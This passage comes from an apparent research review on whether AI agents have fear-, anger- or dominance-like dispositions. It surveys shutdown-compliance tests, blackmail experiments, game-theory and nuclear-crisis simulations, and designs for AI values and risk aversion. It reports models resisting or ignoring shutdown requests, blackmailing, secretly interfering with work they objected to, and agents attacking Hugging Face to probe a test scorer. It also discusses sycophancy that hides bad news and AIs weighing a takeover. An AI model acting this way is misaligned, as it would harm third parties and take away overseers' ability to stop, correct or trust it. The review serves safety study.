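A trial of therapy chatbots, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cites such findings but calls the anxiety "metaphorical". The word is sensible, because anxious answers are a likely continuation of a story about violence. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions*, an experiment on chatting with AI, researchers told GPT-4 to mimic anxiety, and it wrote far more negative messages. So anxious words show that a model can express anxiety in the right context, but not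 that it will act on it.

Questionnaires can also miss a disposition, because developers may train a model to deny wanting to survive without changing what it does. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes earlier questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The paper also has a small model choose between "keep" and "stop", and warns that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive. A better test would be to give an agent the traumatic stories just before a shutdown request and see whether it became less likely to comply.

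### What models did in 2026

In the newest large test, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of unfinished, ordinary programming tasks and asked a model what it would do next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request really came from its operator.

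Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of standard programming problems, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Four of the seven models always complied in the tests based on recordings. AI judges rated those tests about as likely to be evaluations as transcripts of genuine use, so the low failure rate probably isn't just due to models behaving well because the test was obvious.

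The signature check made a big difference. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate experiment without signatures. In that experiment, the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or database result that the model was reading, and the model should have ignored it.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
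|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. Distrust of the message explains this much better than fear of shutdown, since an agent that feared shutdown would have more reason to worry about a genuine request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for almost anyone who asked.

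In the real sessions, about 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Across the three sets of tasks, the most common reasons models gave were that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. None of the main categories of reasons concerned survival, although up to 17% of cases fell under "other". Many models gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

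Models also sometimes failed to stop because they misread the request. When requests were unsigned, the least effective was a warning that the model had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop. Models failed to comply with it in 31% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2. When Kimi K3 received the same warning in the main tests, it treated the order to stop as a deadline, writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

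### Has the behaviour grown or shrunk?

Blackmail has declined sharply in Claude models. The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its tests. The earliest results deserve some caution, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of Kutasov's research, says that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic didn't train those later models on such scenarios, so their good scores are stronger evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, though this is the developer's general judgement.

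Other companies' models are harder to compare over time. GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in about nine runs in ten in Palisade's original test, while their successors GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 almost always complied with verified requests in the newer test. But Palisade's test let the models interfere with the shutdown itself, while the newer one mostly measures whether they stop when told. In the role-swapping test, OpenAI's rate rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat to 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat.

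Models still act against their operators for other reasons. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found models from several developers interfering with work they objected to, usually openly but sometimes in secret. The researchers were looking for failures in simulated workplaces, so they caution against using the rates they found to rank models or predict ordinary behaviour.

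Open resistance to a clear and verified shutdown request is probably uncommon now, and the most dramatic self-protective behaviour has probably decreased, at least in Claude. Quieter resistance could have increased without being detected. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on these tests.

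## Whether AI agents attack, retaliate or seek control over others

An agent that accepts being switched off could still treat people or other agents badly. In experiments, artificial agents have shot at their rivals, refused to forgive an opponent and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These agents might have something like a drive to fight or dominate. They might also be responding to incentives, playing an assigned role or repeating what they learned from human writing.

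If an agent has a dominance drive, it should keep attacking even when it has nothing left to gain. If incentives explain the attacks, they should stop once attacking no longer benefits the agent. An agent that is playing a role should become gentler when given a gentler role, and one that copies human writing should fight in the situations where people write about fighting, even if fighting leaves it worse off.

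### Agents that fought over apples

Agents that learn only from reward have never read anything, so they can't have copied aggression from human writing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic experiment, in which two such agents play a simple video game called Gathering. An agent scores 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. The agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits score nothing, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself.

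The DeepMind researchers used deep Q-networks, the kind of program to which Lipton and colleagues added a fear model. They trained the agents for 40 million steps under various conditions and measured how often each one fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival away for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or when a hit kept the rival away only briefly.

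An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.5 apples per step. It takes 5 steps to hit the rival and collects nothing during that time. The hit removes the rival for 25 steps.

| | Scarce apples (0.2 grow per step) | Plentiful apples (2 grow per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest per step when sharing | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harvest per step when alone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Extra apples from 25 steps alone | 2.5 | 0 |
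| Apples lost while aiming | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Overall result of attacking | +2 | −2.5 |

When apples are plentiful, the agent can't pick them any faster with the rival gone, so attacking only wastes time. Leibo and colleagues found that in their most abundant settings, even the agents that gave most weight to future rewards didn't learn to attack. In less abundant settings, those agents attacked more than agents that gave future rewards less weight, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

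Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Larger networks made these agents cooperate more, which suggests that intelligence does not in itself bring a wish to dominate. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network helped with whichever skill was harder to learn. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

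This evidence suggests that the agents attacked because of incentives rather than an aggressive drive. It also shows that agents can learn to attack without natural selection, human text or any reward for doing harm. But these agents didn't plan as Russell's coffee robot does. Leibo and colleagues compare the agents' learned behaviour to habit, and a habit can persist after its cause is gone. The firing rates describe agents only in the conditions where they trained, so we can't tell from them whether an agent trained where food was scarce would attack less where it was plentiful.

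*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies how to get language models to write strategies for the players in Gathering and in Cleanup, a game in which an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 points from another. Cleanup would allow a good test for something like anger. If an agent punished a rival on the last move, when the punishment could no longer change what anybody did, it would be giving up points just to hurt the rival.

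### Retaliation in repeated games

Unlike the apple pickers, language models are trained on a lot of text about revenge. Researchers often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to test whether these models keep retaliating after being wronged. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives typical scores for one player.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
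|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting scores 1 point more whatever the other player does, yet two players who both cooperate do much better than two who both defect.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. After that single defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It did the same when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order or replaced points with dollars.

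This strategy earns the most points, although it also looks like a grudge. With the scores above, GPT-4 would earn 36 points by defecting in the last nine rounds and 27 by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in every round. Its defection in the first round, before the program had done anything to it, fits calculation better than revenge.

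GPT-4's behavior in another version of the game is harder to explain as calculation. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round, although defecting would still have scored more. People also forgive more readily when they know that a partner can make mistakes, so GPT-4 may have learned a human pattern of retaliation, including when to stop. It may also have taken the remark about mistakes as a hint that the researchers wanted it to be nice.

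Other models have been much more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more inclined to cooperate than people. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which newer models made nearly 32,000 decisions, and Payne summarises the results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated and retaliated against those who didn't. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, and Claude adapted to its opponents.

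If retaliation came directly from human writing, models trained on much the same writing should behave more alike. Their differences suggest that a later stage of development, most likely post-training, also matters. The wording of the game strongly affects behavior too. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which describes another such tournament, warns that a prompt calling defection a great strategy would heavily bias the results.

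### Simulated wars

Simulated international crises give a model a country, a history and an army, rather than the two options and minimal story of a prisoner's dilemma. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of these simulations, run with five models that developers have since replaced. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

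All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none clearly de-escalated over the 14 turns. They built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on a country called Purple, partly to "establish Red's dominance in the region". This may reflect the role rather than a dominance drive in the model, because the researchers had given every country goals and had designed some countries to want to change the world order.

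Four of the models had post-training to make them safer. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, had only been pretrained and was far more violent. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of its actions in the neutral scenario, compared with none for GPT-4 and about 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Its explanation for one strike included "We have it! Let's use it," after a remark that many countries have nuclear weapons.

The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that the tendency to escalate comes from pretraining and that post-training restrains it. This evidence would be stronger if GPT-4-Base had understood the task better. Rivera and colleagues expected imprecise answers from a model not trained to follow instructions. A model choosing at random would pick each of the 27 actions about 4% of the time, so a nuclear rate of 7% could partly reflect poor instruction-following.

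### Payne's nuclear crises

In the 2026 study, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once. The models played 21 games, with crises that ranged from a quarrel over an ally to a threat to the regime's survival.

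The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten a country's cities and its ability to fight.

| Share of games in which the model... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went at least as far as threatening a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
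| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Models rarely backed down. After one side took a nuclear action, whether a threat or a strike, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

Some of these figures overstate what the models chose to do. Payne's simulation included random accidents, which always replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that these accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Both accidents were GPT-5.2's, so its 14% in the table comes entirely from accidents. Payne reports this too, though elsewhere he describes GPT as willing to escalate to full nuclear war. There were 46 accidents across the 21 games, and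 a single one could push a game into tactical nuclear war or provoke the other side. The essay also objects that the game rewarded aggression, since the more aggressive players tended to win.

The accidents can't explain the most striking result, that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In the nine games without one, it was restrained, seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time it faced another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time it played and won six of its eight games against other models. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a wave of nuclear strikes on the last turn.

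A model with a dominance drive should have wanted to win the open-ended games as well. GPT-5.2's change better fits a response to incentives, because losing at a deadline is final and a player about to lose everything has little reason for caution. But something like the desperation that made Claude more likely to blackmail someone would produce the same pattern, and nobody measured it in GPT-5.2. The deadlines were also tied to particular crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

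### Imitation, assigned roles and missing fear

Rivera and colleagues suggested that language models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how they end. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, make the same point in cautioning against reading too much into Payne's results. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats believable. Officials usually express their doubts in private, so a model that learned from the public record would pick up only the threats.

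This would explain why the models were less cautious than people tend to be in similar war games, a difference Rivera and colleagues note. The models had learned from what people write about nuclear war, which may be a poor guide to what people do when they have to decide. Learning from war fiction could have a similar effect. In one game, Gemini threatened its opponent's cities and declared that "we either win together or perish together", which sounds more like a film villain's dialogue than something a head of government would say.

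The imitation hypothesis still needs a direct test, and it doesn't explain why the models differed so much. GPT-5.2 and Claude presumably both learned from the classic works on nuclear strategy. But in the crisis about an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without firing a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini threatened strategic strikes within 16 turns. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's post-training taught it to value restraint for its own sake, though he says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

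The models' instructions probably matter at least as much. Payne told them that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the recklessness was role-playing. One scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited this warning and its role as the aggressor as reasons to threaten a strategic strike. The grudges were also partly a result of Payne's design, because the simulation let the models' memories of old events fade, except for serious betrayals, which stayed vivid.

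None of this behavior looks much like rage. Claude was the most calculating player. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually went further than it had announced, but it stopped short of full nuclear war in every game. The "anger" vector, by contrast, made a model throw away its own leverage in the blackmail scenario.

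Payne suggests that the models may have been dangerous because they lacked fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were intensely afraid during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and their fear may have helped to prevent a war. A model can reason about nuclear weapons without dreading them. Payne's suggestion fits Anthropic's finding that reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common. Payne also offers another explanation, that the human taboo on nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks and has survived since 1945 because no crisis has tested it hard enough. And a model that recognizes the crisis as a game has no reason to be afraid, just as people have no reason to fear the bombs in a board game.

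### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents also attacked a real organisation, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why they did it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to the agents' messages and to the reasoning that many of them wrote down.

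The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for another way to pass.

This is good evidence that incentives can lead AI agents to attack. The agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face, and METR's account of their motive doesn't involve revenge or a wish for power over the company. They attacked because they thought it would help them find something they wanted, though their lack of hostility didn't make the attack less harmful to Hugging Face.

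This evidence is limited because METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the huge volume of material. Written reasoning can also omit part of what drives behaviour, as Claude's sometimes did when steering it towards "desperate" made it cheat. Something similar could have influenced the agents METR studied, many of which also faced impossible tasks.

### Models that give way too easily

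Other evidence suggests that language models are too submissive. The best-known sign is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when those users are wrong. Heylighen would expect this, partly because he thinks a language model gets its goals from its user's prompts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's obedience to fake shutdown requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5's willingness to make way for weaker models also look submissive. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents but still yielded to their pressure. It remained restrained even though it predicted that they would see this as weakness.

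GPT-5.2 gave way even though doing so lost it the game, and its stated reason was to avoid a nuclear war. Payne's suggestion about post-training explains this better than fear does, since a frightened animal gives way to protect itself. People who rate a model's answers prefer polite and harmless ones, and a model that learned to produce them might stay polite even when it is invaded in the game.

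Sycophancy is weaker evidence of a gentle temperament than it seems, because a model can be submissive towards its user and aggressive towards everyone else. If Heylighen is right that models take their goals from prompts, they will take aggressive goals from them too. When Claude threatened a strategic strike, it was partly doing as it was told, since the scenario had cast it as the aggressor and urged it to act while it had the chance.

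Flattery can also be a way to gain influence. Somebody who always agrees with the boss may be hoping for promotion. Byrnes expects a wish for approval to lead to both flattery and hiding bad news. An agent that told its operator a flawed plan was safe would seem deferential, but the operator would be losing control of the project. Researchers could distinguish deference from manipulation by checking whether an agent still agrees with people who cannot reward it, give it more access or switch it off.

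## Which of these systems to write into an agent's values

A designer who wants an agent that neither bullies people nor flatters them has to decide what it should value. Sarma and Hay suggested starting from what people share with other mammals. They informally divided human values into mammalian emotional systems, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the emotional systems, they used Panksepp's list of seven.

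Sarma and Hay didn't expect anyone to write human values down in full. In one of their examples, a household robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. The robot isn't hostile to the pet, but nobody told it that people keep pets for company. Since there are too many such facts to list, they favoured machines that learn what people value by watching them. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

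Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so a machine that infers human values from behaviour needs some starting assumptions. Sarma and Hay proposed basing these on mammalian values. A machine that starts with the assumption that people care for their young, dread separation and enjoy play should need fewer examples to learn what a particular family wants, and should do less damage while it learns. It could learn cultural details later, for instance from books and films.

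Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, revised the three parts. They kept the mammalian systems, perhaps with curiosity added, and on top of them put human elaborations such as storytelling, gift-giving and belonging to a group. The third part became whatever people have concluded by thinking about their values. They also wanted researchers to simulate whole simple animals, from a worm with 302 neurons to a zebrafish with about 10 million, and run the kind of safety tests on them that are used for AI agents. One question was whether some species are more prone than others to reward hacking, which in an animal looks like addiction.

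Neither paper reports an experiment. The earlier one describes a possible comparison, once the technology allows it, between what a machine infers from videos of people and from videos of other mammals. The later one gives the most immediate step as repeating key studies in biology and psychology, because of widespread doubts about whether findings in those fields are reliable. Sarma and colleagues were still collecting suggestions for which studies to repeat. Their proposal is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has no direct evidence yet.

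### Understanding anger and having it

Sarma and Hay describe the behaviour they want from an AI as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". This could mean that the agent starts out expecting people to have RAGE and FEAR, or that the agent has them itself. Their paper supports both readings. They treat the mammalian systems as assumptions for learning about people, but they also imagine an AI built around "a core mammalian goal structure". They also repeat Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, which an agent with its own FEAR would violate.

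An agent that serves people has to understand both systems. A robot nurse should notice that a patient is frightened of the needle, and an agent that handles complaints should recognise when a customer is about to lose his temper. Neither has to share the emotion, just as a vet can understand a dog's aggression without feeling it.

A system can go badly wrong even in understanding human values. Suppose a van cuts in front of a driver, who honks, speeds up and follows it closely for a mile. A system learning human values from his behaviour considers two explanations, that people value retaliation and that people value not being endangered. Suppose the chance of seeing this chase is 60% under the first explanation and only 20% under the second, because tailgating is itself dangerous. If the system initially considered the explanations equally likely, the odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of retaliation.

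Knowing about RAGE doesn't necessarily help, because a system that treats RAGE as one of seven things people value would lean even further towards retaliation. But a system that treats RAGE as a means of dealing with threats and rivals might start with odds of 6 to 1 in favour of safety, which the chase would lower to 2 to 1. If the driver says the next day that he wishes he had let it go, and this is four times as likely if people value safety, the odds rise to 8 to 1.

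The difference matters when the system takes over the driving. If it has concluded that people value retaliation, it will close in on the next van that cuts in front of it, but if it has concluded that they value safety, it will drop back. A system with RAGE of its own might chase the van even though it understands that its passenger doesn't want it to.

Sarma and Hay borrow from negotiation theory the distinction between a position and the value behind it. Two friends who argue over Indian or Italian food have conflicting positions, but if one really wants spice and the other wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. Likewise, chasing the van could be the driver's position, and safety or respect could be the value behind it.

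But people do seem to enjoy retaliating. Chester and DeWall (2015), in *The pleasure of revenge*, scanned the brains of 69 people during a task that measured aggression, and concluded that provocation makes aggression more rewarding. People with more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, tended to have more violence in their past. People retaliated less if this region was better connected to a part of the brain that regulates behaviour. So a machine that observes people will find both an appetite for revenge and an effort to control it, and a list of mammalian systems isn't enough to decide which of the two the machine should serve.

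In some kinds of agent, it is also hard to separate understanding an emotion from having it. In Claude, the same "desperate" vector was active for both the executive and the model itself, so removing it could make the model worse at understanding desperate people.

### Copying, weakening or leaving out a system

For each system, designers can copy it at human strength, weaken it or leave it out.

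| Choice | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it | People have long experience of how the system behaves | The agent has human faults, possibly with far more power |
| Weaken it | The system can still do whatever useful work it does | A strong enough provocation still sets it off |
| Leave it out | The behaviour loses its innate source | The agent may lack something nobody realised the system supplied |

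Long experience of people offers limited reassurance about an AI with human drives. Byrnes points out that such an AI won't grow up with a human body, in a human community or at human speed, so the same drives could produce different behaviour.

Weakening a drive may not be enough for an agent that deals with many people. Suppose an agent retaliates when the size of a provocation, multiplied by the strength of its anger, is more than 5. Halving the strength of its anger from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold for retaliation from a provocation of 5 to one of 10. If one encounter in a thousand includes a provocation above 10, an agent that handles a million encounters a day will still retaliate a thousand times a day.

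Leaving a system out carries a less obvious risk. Byrnes accepts that if a single AI ended up in charge of everything, the whole future might lack whatever its designers had left out, such as laughter or love.

### Byrnes's choice of rewards

Byrnes has the most detailed proposal, which is for brain-like agents. In *Social drives 1*, he splits the brain circuit behind compassion and spite into four kinds of reward.

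| What the reward responds to | If the other person is a friend | If the other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Their feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: it is pleasant when they feel good | Schadenfreude Reward: it is pleasant when they suffer |
| Their feelings about you | Approval Reward: it is pleasant when they feel good about you | Provocation Reward: it is pleasant to upset them |

In 2026 he argued for giving an AI something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leaving out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. He also sees no use for the drive to feel feared.

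Sympathy Reward by itself would be dangerous. An agent that only wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward works against this, because people who care what others think of them come to take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting other people's wishes.

The easiest way to leave out the hostile rewards would be to permanently set the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting to "friend". In people the setting changes, as in the quarrel over pizza in *Social drives 2*, and presumably also when the van cut in front of the driver. Byrnes thinks an agent without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims, using ordinary reasoning to work out how to stop them.

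Byrnes is less sure whether an agent with no capacity for spite could read a spiteful person's emotions. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that people read others' emotions partly by simulating them. When you think about someone else, your brain briefly stops attending to signals from your own body, so it takes whatever feeling your cortex produces at that moment to be theirs. An agent that works the same way might need some capacity for spite, so Byrnes thinks designers may have to keep it at a very low level, or have it present only during training, unless they can find another method that the brain doesn't use.

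If he is right, the vet is a misleading comparison for brain-like agents, which might need to have a little of an emotion to recognise it. But his account of the circuit is a hypothesis, and people with very different temperaments do understand one another to some extent.

### What could still go wrong

Even an agent with the right rewards might apply them to the wrong things. It could care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes notes that people often avoid sympathising with someone when doing so would be unpleasant, and an agent could learn to do the same.

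He also worried for a long time that approval only restrains those who might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out. An agent far more capable than any human could plan lies that nobody could discover, or win people's admiration by tampering with their brains. He eventually decided that pride in one's own honesty can survive without a risk of exposure, but not automatically.

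The two rewards could also combine badly. An agent that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow society's norms could satisfy both desires by gradually changing the norms until heroin drips were socially acceptable. Byrnes thinks there must be some strength of Sympathy Reward that is enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.

Another weakness of approval is that an agent can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. Byrnes's favourite plan at present, though he expects it to fail, therefore combines approval with an innate dislike of confusion. He credits his own scruples about honesty to such a dislike, and hopes it would lead an agent to take pride in working things out and telling people the truth, even when they don't want to hear it.

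His case for leaving out spite is stronger than his case that sympathy and approval will be enough. To justify leaving out spite, he only needs to show that something else can supply each of its advantages, and the only possible exception so far is the side effect on reading emotions. To show that the rewards of sympathy and approval are enough, he would need to know how these rewards would work in an agent much more powerful than the people whose approval it wants, and there is no human example of that.

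*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether designers need to give agents human-like drives. It argues that an agent's motives only need to produce safe behaviour whenever it has a real chance to do something dangerous. A firm refusal to deceive people could do that without any wish for approval. The essay concedes that an agent with long-term aims might still find a harmful plan that its principles did not rule out.

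### Caution and indignation

Some parts of FEAR and RAGE may be worth imitating. The best evidence for keeping some caution is that Claude blackmailed people more often when researchers reduced its "nervous" vector. Fear can also react faster than planning, which matters for a robot near a staircase. But an agent that fears for itself has a reason to resist being switched off, and Howard's simulated robots kept avoiding places after the danger had gone. Caution about harming others doesn't give an agent that reason to resist, though it could still persist after the danger has gone.

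The argument for indignation is that it deters cheating. If a supplier cheats a purchasing agent out of $100 and recovering the money would cost $150, an agent that considers only this order will let it go, and suppliers who know this will cheat it again. An indignant agent would spend the $150, and suppliers would learn not to cheat it.

But an agent doesn't need indignation to do this. If it expects 20 more orders from the same supplier, it stands to lose another $2,000, so contesting the first $100 is worthwhile. If it expects no more orders, its operator can tell it to contest every fraud. Indignation also depends on the agent's judgement of who is in the wrong. Lynch and colleagues found models interfering with work they objected to, sometimes in secret, and stronger indignation would probably make that worse. The case for writing some caution into an agent's values is therefore stronger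 than the case for including any indignation.

### Risk aversion as a substitute for fear

Designers could also get caution without copying fear. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is that if an AI turns out to have goals nobody intended, it will still prefer a safe, modest payment to a gamble on seizing power, so people can pay it to cooperate.

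Their main example gives an AI that controls *x* dollars a utility, or score, of

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e<sup>−*x*/100</sup>

The score rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. A guaranteed $100 scores 0.63. A 10% chance of any sum, however large, scores at most 0.10, which is less than a guaranteed $11 scores. An AI that valued every dollar equally would rate a 10% chance of a billion dollars a million times as highly as a guaranteed $100.

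Suppose this AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, gets nothing if it fails, and sees only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it. Cooperating is better for it if 0.51 × *u*(*x*) is more than 0.50, which requires an offer of about $394. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying far more, both to leave a margin for error and because the AI's interests might matter morally.

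Like fear, this makes an agent turn down dangerous gambles. It doesn't rely on an alarm that particular sights can trigger, so a phobia is less likely. But it applies only to the agent's own resources and doesn't make the agent reluctant to hurt anyone.

Too much risk aversion causes other problems. An AI whose score levelled off after a few dollars would give up a 51% chance of $394 to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. A risk-averse AI might also disobey instructions that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. If it cared only about human welfare, it might even try to wipe people out to spare them a worse fate. MacAskill and Thornley advise companies not to combine risk aversion with a goal like that.

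A language model trained to choose safe bets might also become timid, unambitious or full of regret, because human writing often portrays people who avoid risks that way. An attempt to avoid building in fear could then produce something much like it. MacAskill and Thornley suggest testing for this.

Byrnes objects that risk aversion is very different from kindness. A ruthless agent that hates risk will wait until it has an excellent plan. He also doubts that paying the agent would get good advice. If people check its plans and reject the ones they don't understand, the agent does better by proposing something that merely sounds convincing. If they approve everything, it can take what it wants without risk. An agent with a hundred sources of income also has no special reason to care about one more offer of $500.

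A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly worried that such AIs would rebel only once it was too late for people to respond, so they would lose the warning a failed early attempt might give. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its real goals would give the same warning without the damage.

MacAskill and Thornley accept that payment won't deter an AI that is nearly certain to win. No payment can be worth more than 1 in the formula, so an AI that was 99% sure of being paid and 99.5% sure of a successful takeover would choose the takeover, however much it was offered. They are counting on earlier, weaker AIs to help make later ones safe, but Byrnes is pessimistic about how much those earlier AIs could do while people still had them under control.

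## How training can strengthen or weaken these dispositions

Even after designers have decided what an agent should value, training can produce habits that nobody chose. A language model could gain or lose a disposition through the text it learns to predict, the character that post-training gives it, or the behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards.

### Pretraining on better examples

Claude's emotion vectors seem to come mostly from pretraining, so Anthropic's researchers suggest including more examples of resilience under pressure and of warmth with appropriate boundaries in the pretraining text. They think the examples might work better if some of the characters were AI assistants, or Claude itself.

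In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action would help an AI achieve almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to itself.

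For about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had also generated documents about AIs in similar situations. Two versions of the model were trained on some of these documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
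| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. The fall to 9% is much more impressive, and the 6% in the last column shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good examples show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contained almost nothing about such choices.

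The filter removed text about evil computers but left in all the text about humans who take revenge or panic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models copy descriptions of AI in their training data than that they copy descriptions of angry or frightened people.

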